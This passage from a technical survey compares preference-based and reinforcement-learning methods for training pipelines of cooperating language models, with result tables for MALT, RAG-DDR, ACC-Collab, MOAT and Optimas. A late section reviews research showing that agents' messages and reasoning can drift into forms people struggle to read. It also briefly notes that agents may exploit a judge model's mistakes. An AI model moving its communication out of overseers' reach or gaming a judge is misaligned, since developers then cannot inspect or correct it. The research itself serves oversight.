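Motwani, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *MALT*, do this for a pipeline of three language models. A generator answers a question, a verifier criticises the answer, and a refiner reads both and writes the final answer. All three start as copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different prompts. The method builds its preference pairs in four steps:

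1. The generator writes three answers to each training question. The verifier writes three critiques of each answer, and the refiner writes three final answers from each critique. This gives 27 final answers.

2. A program compares each final answer with the known correct one and gives it a value of 1 or 0.

3. The program works backwards. A critique's value is the average over its three final answers, and a first answer's value is the average over the nine final answers that came from it.

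4. Outputs with a value above 0.5 count as correct and the rest as incorrect. Each correct output forms a pair with each incorrect sibling, meaning an output that the same model wrote in the same context.

These values measure how useful an output is to the rest of the pipeline. A first answer with a slip that the verifier nearly always catches can have a value of 8/9, so there is little reason to train the generator to avoid that slip. However, the value is an average over untrained verifiers and refiners, while the jointly best generator would depend on the soft value.

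The threshold in the fourth step loses information. Each value is based on only nine final answers. Siblings with values of 8/9 and 5/9 form no pair, although one is much better, while siblings with values of 5/9 and 4/9 do. Siblings with values of 4/9 and 0 form no pair either, so hard questions contribute few pairs for the generator and verifier.

Chance also affects the labels. If two first answers each have a true value of 0.5 and the nine outcomes are independent, the answers land on opposite sides of the threshold half the time, and the label is then arbitrary. A critique is scored from only three outcomes, so one with a true value of 0.6 ends up in the wrong class about 35% of the time.

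Motwani and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.5 as a compromise, because a lower one would provide more examples of correct outputs but let in worse ones. They suggest raising it towards 1 if training runs for several rounds.

They also give a proof that training on these labels leads to the best policy for the rounded values. That policy makes every output labelled correct more likely, relative to those labelled incorrect, by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. With their $\beta$ of 0.2, the factor is about 148, whether the output's value before rounding was 1 or 0.51. The proof assumes that a correct output beats an incorrect one only 73% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model implies for a gap of 1 in value. In the training data the correct output always wins, so the optimum of the loss is more extreme than the policy in the proof.

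*Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out another limit of comparing siblings, which is that the comparison removes whatever value they share. If all three critiques are good, comparing them therefore cannot make all three more likely. MALT partly makes up for this by fine-tuning each model before DPO on all its outputs labelled correct.

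### How much of MALT's gain comes from DPO

The researchers trained and tested the pipeline separately on three sets of questions: MATH, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA (CSQA), which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Each set provided between 7,000 and 10,000 training questions and about 2,000 to 6,000 labelled pairs per model. All three models went through the fine-tuning stage, but only the verifier and refiner went on to DPO. To answer a question, the trained pipeline runs three times and returns the most common answer.

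The paper's main results are relative gains of 15.66% on MATH, 7.42% on GSM8K and 9.40% on CSQA. These compare the trained pipeline, using voting, with a single untrained model that answers once, so they include the effects of voting and of using a pipeline as well as training. The paper's other results help separate these effects. Each accuracy below is an average over four runs on random parts of the test set.

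| System | MATH | GSM8K | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained model | 49.50% | 84.25% | 74.50% |
| Untrained pipeline | 51.75% | 84.75% | 77.50% |
| Pipeline with fine-tuning only | 52.50% | 80.00% | 75.50% |
| MALT | 52.25% | 83.50% | 77.50% |
| Untrained pipeline, with voting | 53.50% | 87.00% | 79.00% |
| Pipeline with fine-tuning only, with voting | 53.75% | 86.75% | 76.00% |
| MALT, with voting | 57.25% | 90.50% | 81.50% |

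MALT is 2.5 to 3.75 points better than the untrained pipeline with voting, but no better overall without it. Motwani and colleagues report that the trained models occasionally hallucinate, which voting corrects. The training seems to have made the right answer the most common one for more questions, without making a single run more reliable.

The best estimate of what DPO adds is the difference between the last two rows, which is 3.5 points on MATH, 3.75 on GSM8K and 5.5 on CSQA. These differences are roughly two to four standard errors, given the variation between runs, so DPO probably helps. On a harder version of GSM8K that adds a condition to each question, and that neither pipeline had trained on, the gap was 8 points (84.75% against 76.75%).

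DPO did not help the Llama 3.1 generator. Its accuracy on MATH was 52.25% after fine-tuning and 51.25% after fine-tuning and DPO, a difference small enough to be chance. Motwani and colleagues think this is because Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 with DPO on similar data. A test with Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Base, which had no such training, supports their explanation. DPO on the generator alone raised its GSM8K accuracy from 63.50% with fine-tuning to 68.75%. Even without voting, the whole Qwen pipeline reached 71.00%, compared with 62.50% with fine-tuning only.

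The researchers also replaced one trained Llama model at a time with its untrained version. Accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points, and they conclude that all three models benefit from training. Puzzlingly, on GSM8K and CSQA, the pipelines with two trained models and one untrained model did no better than the fully untrained pipeline. The labels came from runs with untrained partners, so one would expect each trained model to help untrained partners too. The trained models may only work well together, but the differences are only a few points on small test samples, so this could also be noise.

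One of the paper's examples shows the behaviour that training is meant to produce. In a word problem, a boy has two sisters and twice as many brothers, and the first answer wrongly gave him four siblings. The untrained verifier repeated the error and approved the answer. The trained verifier counted two sisters and four brothers and called for a correction.

### Ranking candidates by the final answer

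In *RAG-DDR*, Li, Mei and colleagues (2024) train a pipeline that answers questions from retrieved documents. One model, which they call the knowledge refinement module, decides whether to keep each document, and another writes an answer from those that remain. DDR stands for "differentiable data rewards", although the pipeline passes a score, not a gradient, back from the answer to the first model.

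To train the filter, the researchers give the answering model each of the top 100 retrieved documents separately and score each answer against a reference. "Keep" is preferred to "discard" for the document that produced the best answer, and "discard" is preferred to "keep" for the one that produced the worst. Both options in a pair concern the same question and document, so their contexts match even though the ranking compares different documents.

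Each label records whether keeping a document is better than discarding it, but the ranking does not measure this directly. That would require comparing the final answers with and without the document. The highest-ranked document may be useless for a question the answering model gets right anyway, and the lowest-ranked may be harmless. The model also receives each document alone during labelling but five together in use, so two documents that help only in combination can both get low scores.

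The answering model comes last, so the program can score its outputs directly. The method samples 25 answers to each question at five temperatures and pairs the best with the worst. Some candidates come from the model without any documents, so that it can learn when to rely on its own knowledge. This still meets the shared-context condition, because the loss computes both probabilities given the same documents, even when the model wrote an answer without them.

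The training data consisted of about 33,000 questions from ten datasets. The filter was Llama-3-8B, and the answering model was either another Llama-3-8B or the smaller MiniCPM-2.4B. The table shows average scores across six tests, which cover factual questions, questions that require several documents, and dialogue. Four tests measure accuracy and two measure overlap with a reference text, so the averages are only a rough summary.

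| System | MiniCPM-2.4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.6 | 36.7 |
| DPO on the filter only | 34.0 | 37.3 |
| DPO on the answering model only | 39.5 | 41.9 |
| DPO on both | 40.0 | 42.3 |
| Answering model fine-tuned on the preferred answers | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| Answering model fine-tuned on reference answers | 34.5 | 40.9 |

Li and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all of the gain comes from the answering model. When they added a model that summarises the documents, training the answering model alone raised the average from 35.6 to 39.1, and training the other two models as well raised it only to 39.6. Assigning credit to earlier models therefore contributed little here.

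The last two rows separate the effect of DPO from that of fine-tuning better than the MALT experiments do. Fine-tuning on the same preferred answers gave little or no improvement, so DPO's gain over fine-tuning must come from the dispreferred answers and the DPO loss. With Llama, however, fine-tuning on the reference answers came within a point of DPO.

Longer answers may explain some of the improvement. The tests check answers by matching text, and a longer answer is more likely to contain the right words. After DPO, MiniCPM's answers were two to five times as long on the four accuracy tests. Llama's answers grew by at most about a third, but its scores still rose by five points, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

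Li and colleagues also trained both models independently, each with an untrained partner. The average score was 39.7 with MiniCPM and 42.1 with Llama, within a point of the results from training one model after the other. Their figures contradict their claim that training in sequence was better on every task. With Llama, for instance, independent training scored 37.4 on questions that require several documents, while the two sequential versions scored 36.9 and 37.3.

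### Steering a discussion both ways

MALT and RAG-DDR can only use good outputs that the models already produce. If all 27 final answers to a question are wrong, MALT gets no pair from that question. *ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Yao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this limit by giving the models the correct answer while they generate the training data.

Their pipeline has an actor, which answers questions, and a critic, which comments on the answers. The two discuss each question for five rounds, and the actor's last answer is taken as the final one. The value of a response at any point is the chance that the discussion will end in the correct answer. The researchers estimate this chance by simulating one further round several times and averaging the accuracy.

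In each round, the model whose turn it is writes three responses to the discussion so far: one as usual, one with an instruction to support the correct answer, and one with an instruction to support a wrong answer. If the response steered towards the correct answer is worth at least $\varepsilon$ more than the usual one, the two form a pair in which the steered response is preferred. If the response steered towards a wrong answer is worth at least $\varepsilon$ less than the usual one, the two form a pair in which the usual response is preferred. Otherwise the method discards the example.

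This rule depends on the gap between the two values, not on a fixed threshold. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, values of 0.9 and 0.6 form a pair, while 0.51 and 0.49 do not. MALT does the reverse. A steered response that raises the chance of success from 0 to 0.4 also forms a pair, so hard questions can contribute training data.

The drawback is that a model that knows the answer can work backwards to a justification. Estornell and colleagues checked for this by having GPT-4o judge the reasoning in discussions that had reached the correct answer. The reasoning was more accurate after one round of training in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and test. One of the exceptions was Llama-3 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where accuracy fell from 61% to 57.5%.

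The researchers trained the critic first and then the actor, using DPO with an added fine-tuning term on the preferred response. They tested three base models on five sets of questions with known answers. The table gives average accuracy over the five sets. "Debate" means several untrained models discussing a question, and DebateGPT fine-tunes a model on the results of debates.

| System | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
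|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 75.1% | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| DebateGPT | 76.6% | 72.0% | 73.0% |
| Trained critic, untrained actor | 76.9% | 74.1% | 71.6% |
| Trained actor, untrained critic | 78.7% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| Both trained, one round | 79.1% | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| Both trained, two rounds | 79.4% | 78.5% | 72.7% |

With Llama and Gemma, training the actor alone works about as well as training both models for one round, but with Mistral the critic matters as much as the actor. Part of the actor's gain does not come from collaboration, because on one set of yes-or-no questions its first answers, given before the critic commented, were already more accurate than those of the other methods.

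Gemma did worse than DebateGPT on average, mainly because of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 57.8% with the untrained debate to 51.0% after one round of training. Most of the drop seems to come from training the actor, since a trained actor with an untrained critic scored 51.9%, and an untrained actor with a trained critic scored 56.6%.

It is hard to tell how much of ACC-Collab's gain comes from DPO. The added fine-tuning term also trains the model on responses it wrote with the correct answer in its instructions, and the comparisons above always include both DPO and this term. A comparison with fine-tuning alone on the same preferred responses, like the one for RAG-DDR, would help.

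The trained critic's feedback was more detailed and disagreed with the actor more often, whereas the untrained critic's feedback often began by calling a wrong answer correct. All of these tests used the same kind of questions as training, so it is unclear whether the critic would help with other tasks.

### What the labels cost

To label an output, the developer has to run the pipeline past that output, so the compute needed depends on how many continuations they sample and how far each one runs.

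| Method | Texts per question | Final answers behind a label | Outputs that form a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MALT | 39 | 9 for a first answer, 3 for a critique, 1 for a final answer | Siblings on either side of 0.5 |
| RAG-DDR | About 125 short answers | 1 | Best and worst |
| ACC-Collab | Grows with the number of rounds and simulations | Several, after one further round | Steered and usual responses that differ by at least $\varepsilon$ |

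MALT's tree uses every final answer to label outputs at all three stages, which is efficient for a short pipeline. But the tree grows exponentially with the number of stages. With three branches at each stage, a pipeline of five models would generate 363 texts per question, and a pipeline of ten would generate almost 89,000.

More branches are also an expensive way to reduce noise. Motwani and colleagues bound the chance that an average over $m$ final answers is wrong by at least $\epsilon$:

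$$P\big(|\hat V - V| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$$

To guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence, $m$ must be at least 185. That takes 14 branches per stage, or nearly 3,000 texts per question. With the three branches they used, the version of the bound that covers all 7,500 MATH questions at once only guarantees errors below about 0.87, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound is conservative, but it assumes independent outcomes, and the nine final answers used to estimate each value may not be independent because they share three critiques.

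Training can tolerate some wrong labels because it averages over thousands of pairs. RAG-DDR relies on this tolerance more than the other methods do, because each of its labels depends on one particular answer. It runs the later model only once on each candidate and takes the most probable output, so repeating the process would give the same label. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, many documents will also tie for best or worst.

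ACC-Collab avoids exponential growth by simulating only one further round. With five simulations per estimate, the three versions of each response need 15 simulated rounds in total, no matter how long the discussion is. The estimate therefore misses any effect that takes longer to appear, such as a question from the critic that leads to the right answer two rounds later.

*BranPO* (2026) saves computation by branching only near the end of a run and reusing the compute-heavy part before it. This suits search agents, whose errors occur mostly near the end, but it would provide no pairs for a planner at the start of a pipeline.

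*TPO* (2024) paired correct solutions with incorrect ones of varying quality and found that DPO worked best when the incorrect solutions were moderately bad. The model learned little from very bad solutions and had difficulty learning from nearly correct ones. This result counts slightly against RAG-DDR's choice of the best and worst candidates, and more clearly against MALT's pairs with values close to 0.5.

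### When people judge the final output

All three methods rely on known correct answers, so a program can score thousands of final outputs in almost no time or compute. Someone has to judge an itinerary or a set of images, and people usually compare outputs instead of scoring them.

For each question, MALT's tree contains 39 pairs of siblings, made up of 3 pairs of first answers, 9 of critiques and 27 of final answers. Comparing one final output from each side of every pair would take 39 judgements per question, or about 290,000 for the 7,500 training questions of MATH. Anthropic's dialogue dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues used, has 170,000 judgements.

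One judgement per pair would not be very reliable either. Suppose the better of two outlines leads to the preferred text 70% of the time. A single comparison would then identify the wrong outline as better 30% of the time. Taking the majority of nine comparisons reduces this to 10%, but takes nine times as much work.

A developer could fit a reward model to a smaller number of judgements and use it to score every final output. This requires the reward model that DPO was designed to avoid. It also makes a fixed score threshold meaningless, because comparisons determine the rewards for each request only up to an additive constant. Rules based on the difference between siblings' scores still work, because the constant cancels.

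Two other parts of these methods would need replacing. ACC-Collab steers towards a correct answer, and there is none if people merely prefer some outputs to others. MALT's voting counts identical answers, and two essays are almost never identical, so MALT couldn't use the voting stage, on which its gains with Llama depend.

A language model can replace the human judge. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that coaches people to change their habits, because expert judgements would be too expensive. At selected points in a conversation, the coach writes several replies, and the conversation continues from each. A judge model scores every reply from 1 to 5 for empathy and for two skills in handling a client's reasons for and against change. A reply's value on each scale is its score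 plus a discounted average of the values of the replies that follow.

One reply is preferred to another only if it is at least as good on all three scales and better on at least one. This rule avoids having to weigh empathy against the other skills, but it produces no pair when each reply is better on a different scale. Long and colleagues report strong agreement between the judge's preferences and people's rankings. They describe the pairs in one place as replies to the same conversation and in another as replies at the same depth of the tree, but replies at the same depth don't necessarily share a context.

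Scoring every reply also changes what the labels measure. MALT's verifier gets credit only if the final answer is right, whereas the coach gets credit for each reply the judge rates highly. Scoring each reply gives more information per conversation but also more opportunities to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Another option is to have a person or a model compare two complete runs by a team of models and to discard ties, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*. They note that few preference datasets exist for teams and that many tasks do not divide into meaningful subtasks, so a dataset made for one model often cannot be adapted. Comparing complete runs requires far fewer judgements than comparing siblings, but when a good writer rescues a poor outline, that outline is again part of the preferred run.

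*Skill or Skip?* (2026) combines the two. It uses a single DPO loss on two sets of pairs to train one model to decide when to use a stored skill. The first set pairs a successful whole run with a failed one. For the second, the researchers have the model continue from the same point with and without the skill, then rank the two continuations by outcome and efficiency. In a pipeline, people could judge the complete runs while automatic checks supply the local pairs, at least for components whose work a program can check.

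## What happens when the models change together

A label that depends on running the rest of a pipeline is valid only for the models in the pipeline at the time. MALT, for example, labels a first answer according to the final answers that the verifier and refiner produce from it. After training changes the verifier, the same first answer may lead to different final answers, so the stored preference pair may favour the wrong output.

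### How preference pairs go stale

Suppose a planner can write either a detailed plan or a broad one. The tool user exists in two versions: A, which has trained mostly on detailed plans, and B, which has trained mostly on broad ones. These invented figures are the shares of runs that succeed:

| | Tool user A | Tool user B |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed plan | 80% | 60% |
| Broad plan | 50% | 90% |

A developer runs each plan once and keeps the pair if exactly one run succeeds. The detailed plan wins 80% of these pairs with tool user A but only 14% with tool user B. At a beta of 1, DPO on the pairs from A makes the odds of a detailed plan four times as high as under the reference model, while DPO on the pairs from B cuts them to about a sixth. A planner trained on pairs from A and then connected to B has therefore been trained towards the plan that works less often with B.

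Old pairs also lose value when a developer trains a single model, because they cover answers that the model no longer gives. But unlike labels in a pipeline, which can become wrong, the labels on these pairs stay correct, because people's opinion of two fixed answers does not depend on the model.

SysDPO-Direct avoids stale labels by using pairs of complete recorded runs. Each label compares two stored final outputs, which later training does not change. In theory, a developer could also avoid stale labels by ranking plans by their soft value, which depends on the reference tool user and not on the current one, but soft values are hard to estimate.

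### The order of updates

The same table shows why the order of training matters. Suppose the pipeline starts with detailed plans and tool user B, so 60% of runs succeed. Suppose also that each update switches one model completely to whatever works best with the other model's latest version.

| Schedule | After the first update | After the second update |
|---|---|---|
| Both models at once | Broad plans, tool user A: 50% | Detailed plans, tool user B: 60% |
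| Planner first, then tool user | Broad plans, tool user B: 90% | No change |
| Tool user first, then planner | Detailed plans, tool user A: 80% | No change |

When both models change at once, each adapts to the other's old behaviour, so they keep swapping behaviours. This happens because the updates are large and the data is out of date. With small updates and data from new runs, both models follow the gradient of the same objective, and the swapping stops.

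Training the models in turns also prevents it, but the result then depends on which model is trained first. If it is the tool user, the pipeline gets stuck at 80%, because changing either model alone would make the pipeline worse.

A developer can train each model once or keep alternating between them. In this example, training each model once is enough because every update makes the full intended change. Real updates usually make only part of that change, so the model trained first has adapted to an older version of its partner, and a second round may help.

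Experiments with language models give some support for training models in turn. In *rSIM* (2025), a planner guides a second model that solves the problem. Training both equally at the same time often led to conflicting updates and poor coordination, so *rSIM* gives the planner a weight of 0.7 in a first stage and 0.3 in a second. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) trains a model to use tools and to predict the next tool call. Mixing the two kinds of update made training collapse early, while alternating them was steadier. This appears to be one model in two roles with different goals, so it is only a loose analogy for training several models.

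Training just one of the models can also be a mistake. *Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) compared jointly training a planner and an executor (the model that carries out the plan) with training one and freezing the other. Joint training did better than either alternative, and training the executor with a frozen planner did worse than working without a planner.

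*Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) trains each model once, first the executor and then the planner, with the executor frozen. The planner therefore adapts to the final executor, but the executor has adapted to the planner as it was before its own training. Adapting may also take time. *PilotRL* (2025) reports a temporary drop in the planner's reward during training, and the researchers suspect that the planner was adapting to what the executor could do.

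All five systems use reinforcement learning on newly generated runs, so they provide little evidence about training on stored preference pairs. With DPO, the order in which models are trained may not always matter. In RAG-DDR, models trained independently scored within a point of models trained one after the other.

### MOAT: a planner and a tool user that take turns

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Capability Gap*, present MOAT, which alternates between DPO for a planner and ordinary fine-tuning for a tool user. Both models first learn the basics from example plans and tool calls. Each round of MOAT then has four steps:

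1. The planner writes 15 plans for each task.

2. For each plan, a program computes how probable the known correct tool calls are under the tool user. The plan that makes them most probable is preferred to the one that makes them least probable.

3. The planner trains on these pairs with DPO.

4. The tool user writes calls for all the sampled plans. A larger model checks these calls against the known solution and corrects them where necessary, and the tool user trains on the result.

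The second step measures probability by perplexity. For a task $x$, a plan $y$ and correct calls $a$ with $|a|$ tokens, this is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|} \log \pi_{\text{tool}}(a_i \mid a_{<i}, x, y)\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means that the tool user gives every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 4 means that the tokens have a typical probability of one in four. This label takes much less computation than MALT's search tree, because it needs only one scoring pass per plan and no sampled continuations. But it requires a correct set of tool calls for every training task.

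In one example, the task is to count the empty flats in a building with 15 floors and 8 flats on each, three quarters of them occupied. A separately trained planner gave two different steps for finding the number of empty flats, and its tool user doubled a wrong intermediate result to get 180. After MOAT, the planner's steps were to find the total number of flats, then the number occupied, then the difference, and the tool user got the correct answer of 30.

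MOAT samples new plans in the second round and scores them with the updated tool user, so the planner's labels don't stay stale for long. But the tool user trains on plans sampled before the planner's DPO step, including the ones the planner has just learned to avoid. Sampling new plans after that step would make its training data closer to the plans it will receive.

The paper reports average improvements over Lumos of 3.1 percentage points on tasks used in training and 4.4 on new ones, both for Mistral-7B only. Lumos trains a planner and a tool user separately. Each score is an average over three tests, one each for mathematics, question answering and web tasks.

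| Base model | Training tasks, Lumos | Training tasks, MOAT | New tasks, Lumos | New tasks, MOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.1 | 44.1 | 49.6 | 52.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.3 | 56.8 | 59.1 | 60.4 |

MOAT scores higher in every comparison, but the average gain of 4.4 points comes almost entirely from one test. Mistral's score on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, rose from 61.9 to 73.7. On the other two new tests, it rose by 1.0 and 0.3 points.

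More training time does not seem to explain MOAT's gains. On a web shopping test, Lumos did not improve steadily when it trained for as many passes over the data as MOAT, and it sometimes got worse. But MOAT also uses a 32-billion-parameter model to correct its tool calls.

It is less clear that the two models need to adapt to each other. In tests with Llama, Zhu and colleagues removed parts of the method and averaged the results on two web tests. The full method scored 46.8. It scored 46.2 without training for the tool user and 44.2 without training for the planner, practically the same as Lumos (44.1). DPO on the planner therefore accounts for most of the gain, and training the tool user as well adds about half a point. In RAG-DDR, by contrast, the last model mattered most, although both models there were trained with DPO.

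### What MOAT's convergence proof leaves open

The paper includes a proof that alternating never makes the pipeline worse and that the pipeline's performance converges. The argument is that DPO does not lower the expected reward while the tool user is fixed, and fine-tuning does not lower it while the planner is fixed. Since performance never falls and has an upper limit, it must approach some value.

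The part about the planner treats low perplexity as equivalent to high reward because the two are correlated. But a plan can have higher perplexity and still be better. Suppose plans P and Q have the same reference calls. After P, the tool user writes them 30% of the time and other calls that work equally well 60% of the time. After Q, it writes them 50% of the time and otherwise fails. Q has the lower perplexity, so MOAT prefers it, although P succeeds 90% of the time and Q only 50%.

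The experiments also suggest that perplexity is only loosely linked to task success. With Mistral, MOAT reduced perplexity by 27% in mathematics and by less than 1% in question answering. Yet among the training tasks, the question-answering score rose by 6.7 points and the mathematics score by only 1.8. The score on the new mathematics test did improve a lot, so perplexity is probably still a useful signal.

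The proof also assumes that each round of DPO improves the expected reward. DPO does not guarantee this, as the earlier example with a single-parameter policy showed. Similarly, fine-tuning can make the training calls more probable on average and still cause more failures, particularly when the planner has changed since it wrote the training plans.

Even if performance never fell, it could converge to a poor value. In the table of plans and tool users, a pipeline that starts at 80% and stays there satisfies the theorem, although 90% is possible. With Mistral, MOAT's gains were marginal by the third round. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the models had reached an equilibrium, but a better one might exist.

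### Optimas: local rewards that keep up with the pipeline

A developer can guard against harmful updates by testing each one on the whole pipeline. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) combines this check with a reward model for every component. Each reward model scores its component's outputs given the input, and should give higher scores to outputs that lead to better final results on average.

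To train these local rewards, the program runs the pipeline up to a component, samples two outputs and runs the remaining components on each. It marks the output with the better average result as preferred and fits the reward model with the same loss as in RLHF. The method then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a component at random and change it to increase its local reward. Depending on the component, this can mean training its weights, rewriting its prompt or adjusting a setting such as the number of documents to retrieve.

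2. Run the pipeline on 20 validation examples and keep the change only if the final score improves.

3. If the change stays, collect some new pairs from the updated pipeline and refit the local rewards.

The third step deals with stale pairs. Changing one component alters how useful the outputs of earlier components are and gives later components unfamiliar inputs. Refitting corrects for both without starting again. The program also reuses older pairs to keep training stable, so some out-of-date labels remain.

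The local rewards ranked pairs of outputs correctly 78% of the time on average, ranging from 65% to 91% across five pipelines. GPT-4o, given 20 examples, did no better than chance. In separate tests on two components, more accurate local rewards led to better final results.

| Pipeline | Unoptimised | Best other method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
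| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Questions requiring several documents | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Programming | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 11.92% for Optimas over the best alternative. However, for product recommendation they compare Optimas with the unoptimised pipeline, although REINFORCE scored higher, and for programming they leave out the unoptimised pipeline, although it scored higher than the other alternatives. Using the highest competing score for each pipeline reduces the average to about 10.6%, though Optimas still comes first on all five.

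Very little of this evidence concerns training several models. Optimas trains the weights of two small Qwen models in the product recommendation pipeline. The other pipelines improve only through prompts, settings and the choice of model. The recommendation test has 99 examples, so the difference between 21.2% and 24.2% is three correct predictions.

Another weakness is that the validation check uses only 20 examples, so a change with no real effect will often appear to help. Reusing the same examples for every decision makes this worse, because the pipeline gradually adapts to them.

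The convergence result claimed for Optimas is weaker than the one claimed for MOAT. Under the proof's assumptions, Optimas reaches a point where no change to a single component would improve the pipeline. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the pipeline at that point need not be the best possible one. The pairing of detailed plans with tool user A is such a point.

Optimas brings back reward models and trains the two Qwen models with PPO. A local reward could also label pairs for DPO. Unlike stored pairs, it can score a new output without running the rest of the pipeline, and a few new comparisons can update all its scores at once. In the recommendation pipeline, training the local rewards took the equivalent of 120 complete runs, and refitting them took another 100.

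### Whether people can still read the messages

Training that rewards a planner for plans that suit a particular tool user does not directly reward plans that people can follow. The KL penalty only partly discourages unusual wording. A developer who reads the intermediate outputs to find mistakes needs to know how much those outputs change during training.

The most relevant experiment is in *Optima* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which is unrelated to Optimas. *Optima* trained two agents, each with only part of the information, to answer questions by exchanging messages. The reward combined answer quality, a penalty for length, and a bonus for text that was probable under the original Llama 3 8B model, used as a measure of readability. A search tree supplied the preference pairs for repeated rounds of DPO, and another version alternated DPO with fine-tuning.

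The table gives results on questions that require several facts. The score, F1, measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Training | Reward | F1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (agents debate in ordinary language) | – | 25.9 | 544 |
| DPO | Complete | 66.1 | 36 |
| DPO | No length penalty | 72.9 | 183 |
| DPO | No readability bonus | 63.0 | 55 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | Complete | 74.2 | 55 |
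| Fine-tuning and DPO | No length penalty | 63.5 | 220 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | No readability bonus | 66.7 | 38 |

DPO with the complete reward shortened the messages by 93%, and the length penalty caused much of this reduction. Removing the readability bonus made the messages shorter in one version and longer in the other, but the score fell in both. The score also fell in the paper's other four comparisons, sometimes only slightly, so readability and performance did not conflict in these experiments.

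In one of the paper's examples, agents were asked which of two films was newer. Agents trained with the bonus exchanged short lists of each film's title and year, while agents trained without it sent only a year and a proposed answer. Someone who knew the question could probably work out what the years meant, but the messages no longer stated it. In another example, an agent trained without the bonus gave so little reasoning that its partner accepted a wrong answer. With the bonus, the partner found the error.

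Chen and colleagues did not ask people to read the messages, and text that is probable under a language model may still be hard to understand. The same model played both agents, so the experiment does not show whether two separate models would develop their own conventions.

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) did include people in their study of a picture-guessing game, *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*. They trained a speaker model to describe one of four images so that a listener could identify it, with a second model acting as the listener during training. They used IPO to train the speaker on pairs of descriptions. The preferred description in each pair was the shortest that led the listener to the right image, and the other was either longer or failed.

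The speaker then played a game with people, using photographs. Over a game, its descriptions became 41% shorter while the listeners' success increased by 16%. By the fourth time an image appeared, people responded 52% faster than they did to a model that had not learned to adapt. Messages tuned to a model can therefore remain useful to people. When the training pairs rewarded success alone, descriptions became 7% longer over a game.

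This result may not apply when both models learn. Vaduguru and colleagues trained only the speaker, so it had to use words as the listener already understood them. The players had also seen the earlier descriptions in the game, and someone who read only a late, short one might not understand it.

If the sender and the receiver both change, they can settle on new meanings. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents first learned to communicate in human language and then trained on a task reward that didn't score their language. Their language drifted substantially.

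Language models can already exchange text that people struggle to read. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress documents into a mixture of symbols, abbreviations and several languages. Llama-3-8B's perplexity on the compressed text was about 18 times its perplexity on the original. University students answered fewer questions correctly from the compressed versions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate. Prompts alone produced this text, so models would not have to learn such a code from scratch during training.

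Reinforcement learning can also make a single model's reasoning harder to follow. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained three small models on school mathematics, either by fine-tuning on written solutions or by rewarding correct final answers. Other models tried to guess each answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. The reward-trained versions of Llama and Gemma produced less legible reasoning, but the reward-trained Qwen, which already solved many of the problems before training, did not. Versions of Llama and Gemma trained from different random seeds were also worse at reading one another's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning.

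Sullivan and Koller prove that limiting language drift also limits the reward a model can reach. But their measure of drift includes the final answer as well as the reasoning, so a model that still reasoned in ordinary English but became more certain of its answers would count as having drifted. The theorem therefore does not show that the best results require unreadable messages.

None of these experiments both trains two separate language models with DPO and has people read their messages before and after training. Researchers could easily add such a test to MOAT or SysDPO by asking people to carry out the planner's instructions. An easier check is to give the trained planner's messages to the original tool user. If success drops sharply, the messages may now depend on conventions that only the trained tool user has learned. MALT's disappointing results when one of its three models was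 untrained may reflect this or just noise, and nobody checked whether the messages had become harder to read.

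## Direct preference losses compared with reinforcement learning for pipelines

Most recent methods for training several language models together use reinforcement learning. They score each complete run instead of comparing pairs of runs, and they generate new runs throughout training.

### Scoring groups of runs

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train a single model on mathematics. *Dr. MAS* (2026) sets out the version for pipelines:

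1. The pipeline runs $N$ times on the same request, with random sampling.

2. A program or a reward model gives each run $s_i$ a score $R_i$ for its final output.

3. The advantage of a run is its score minus the group's average $\mu$, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_R$:
$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma_R}$$

4. Every component becomes more likely to write what it wrote in runs with a positive advantage, and less likely to write what it wrote in the others.

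If $\log p_k(s_i)$ is again the log-probability that component $k$ gives to its own outputs in a run, each step moves its parameters in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\, \nabla_{\theta_k} \log p_k(s_i)$$

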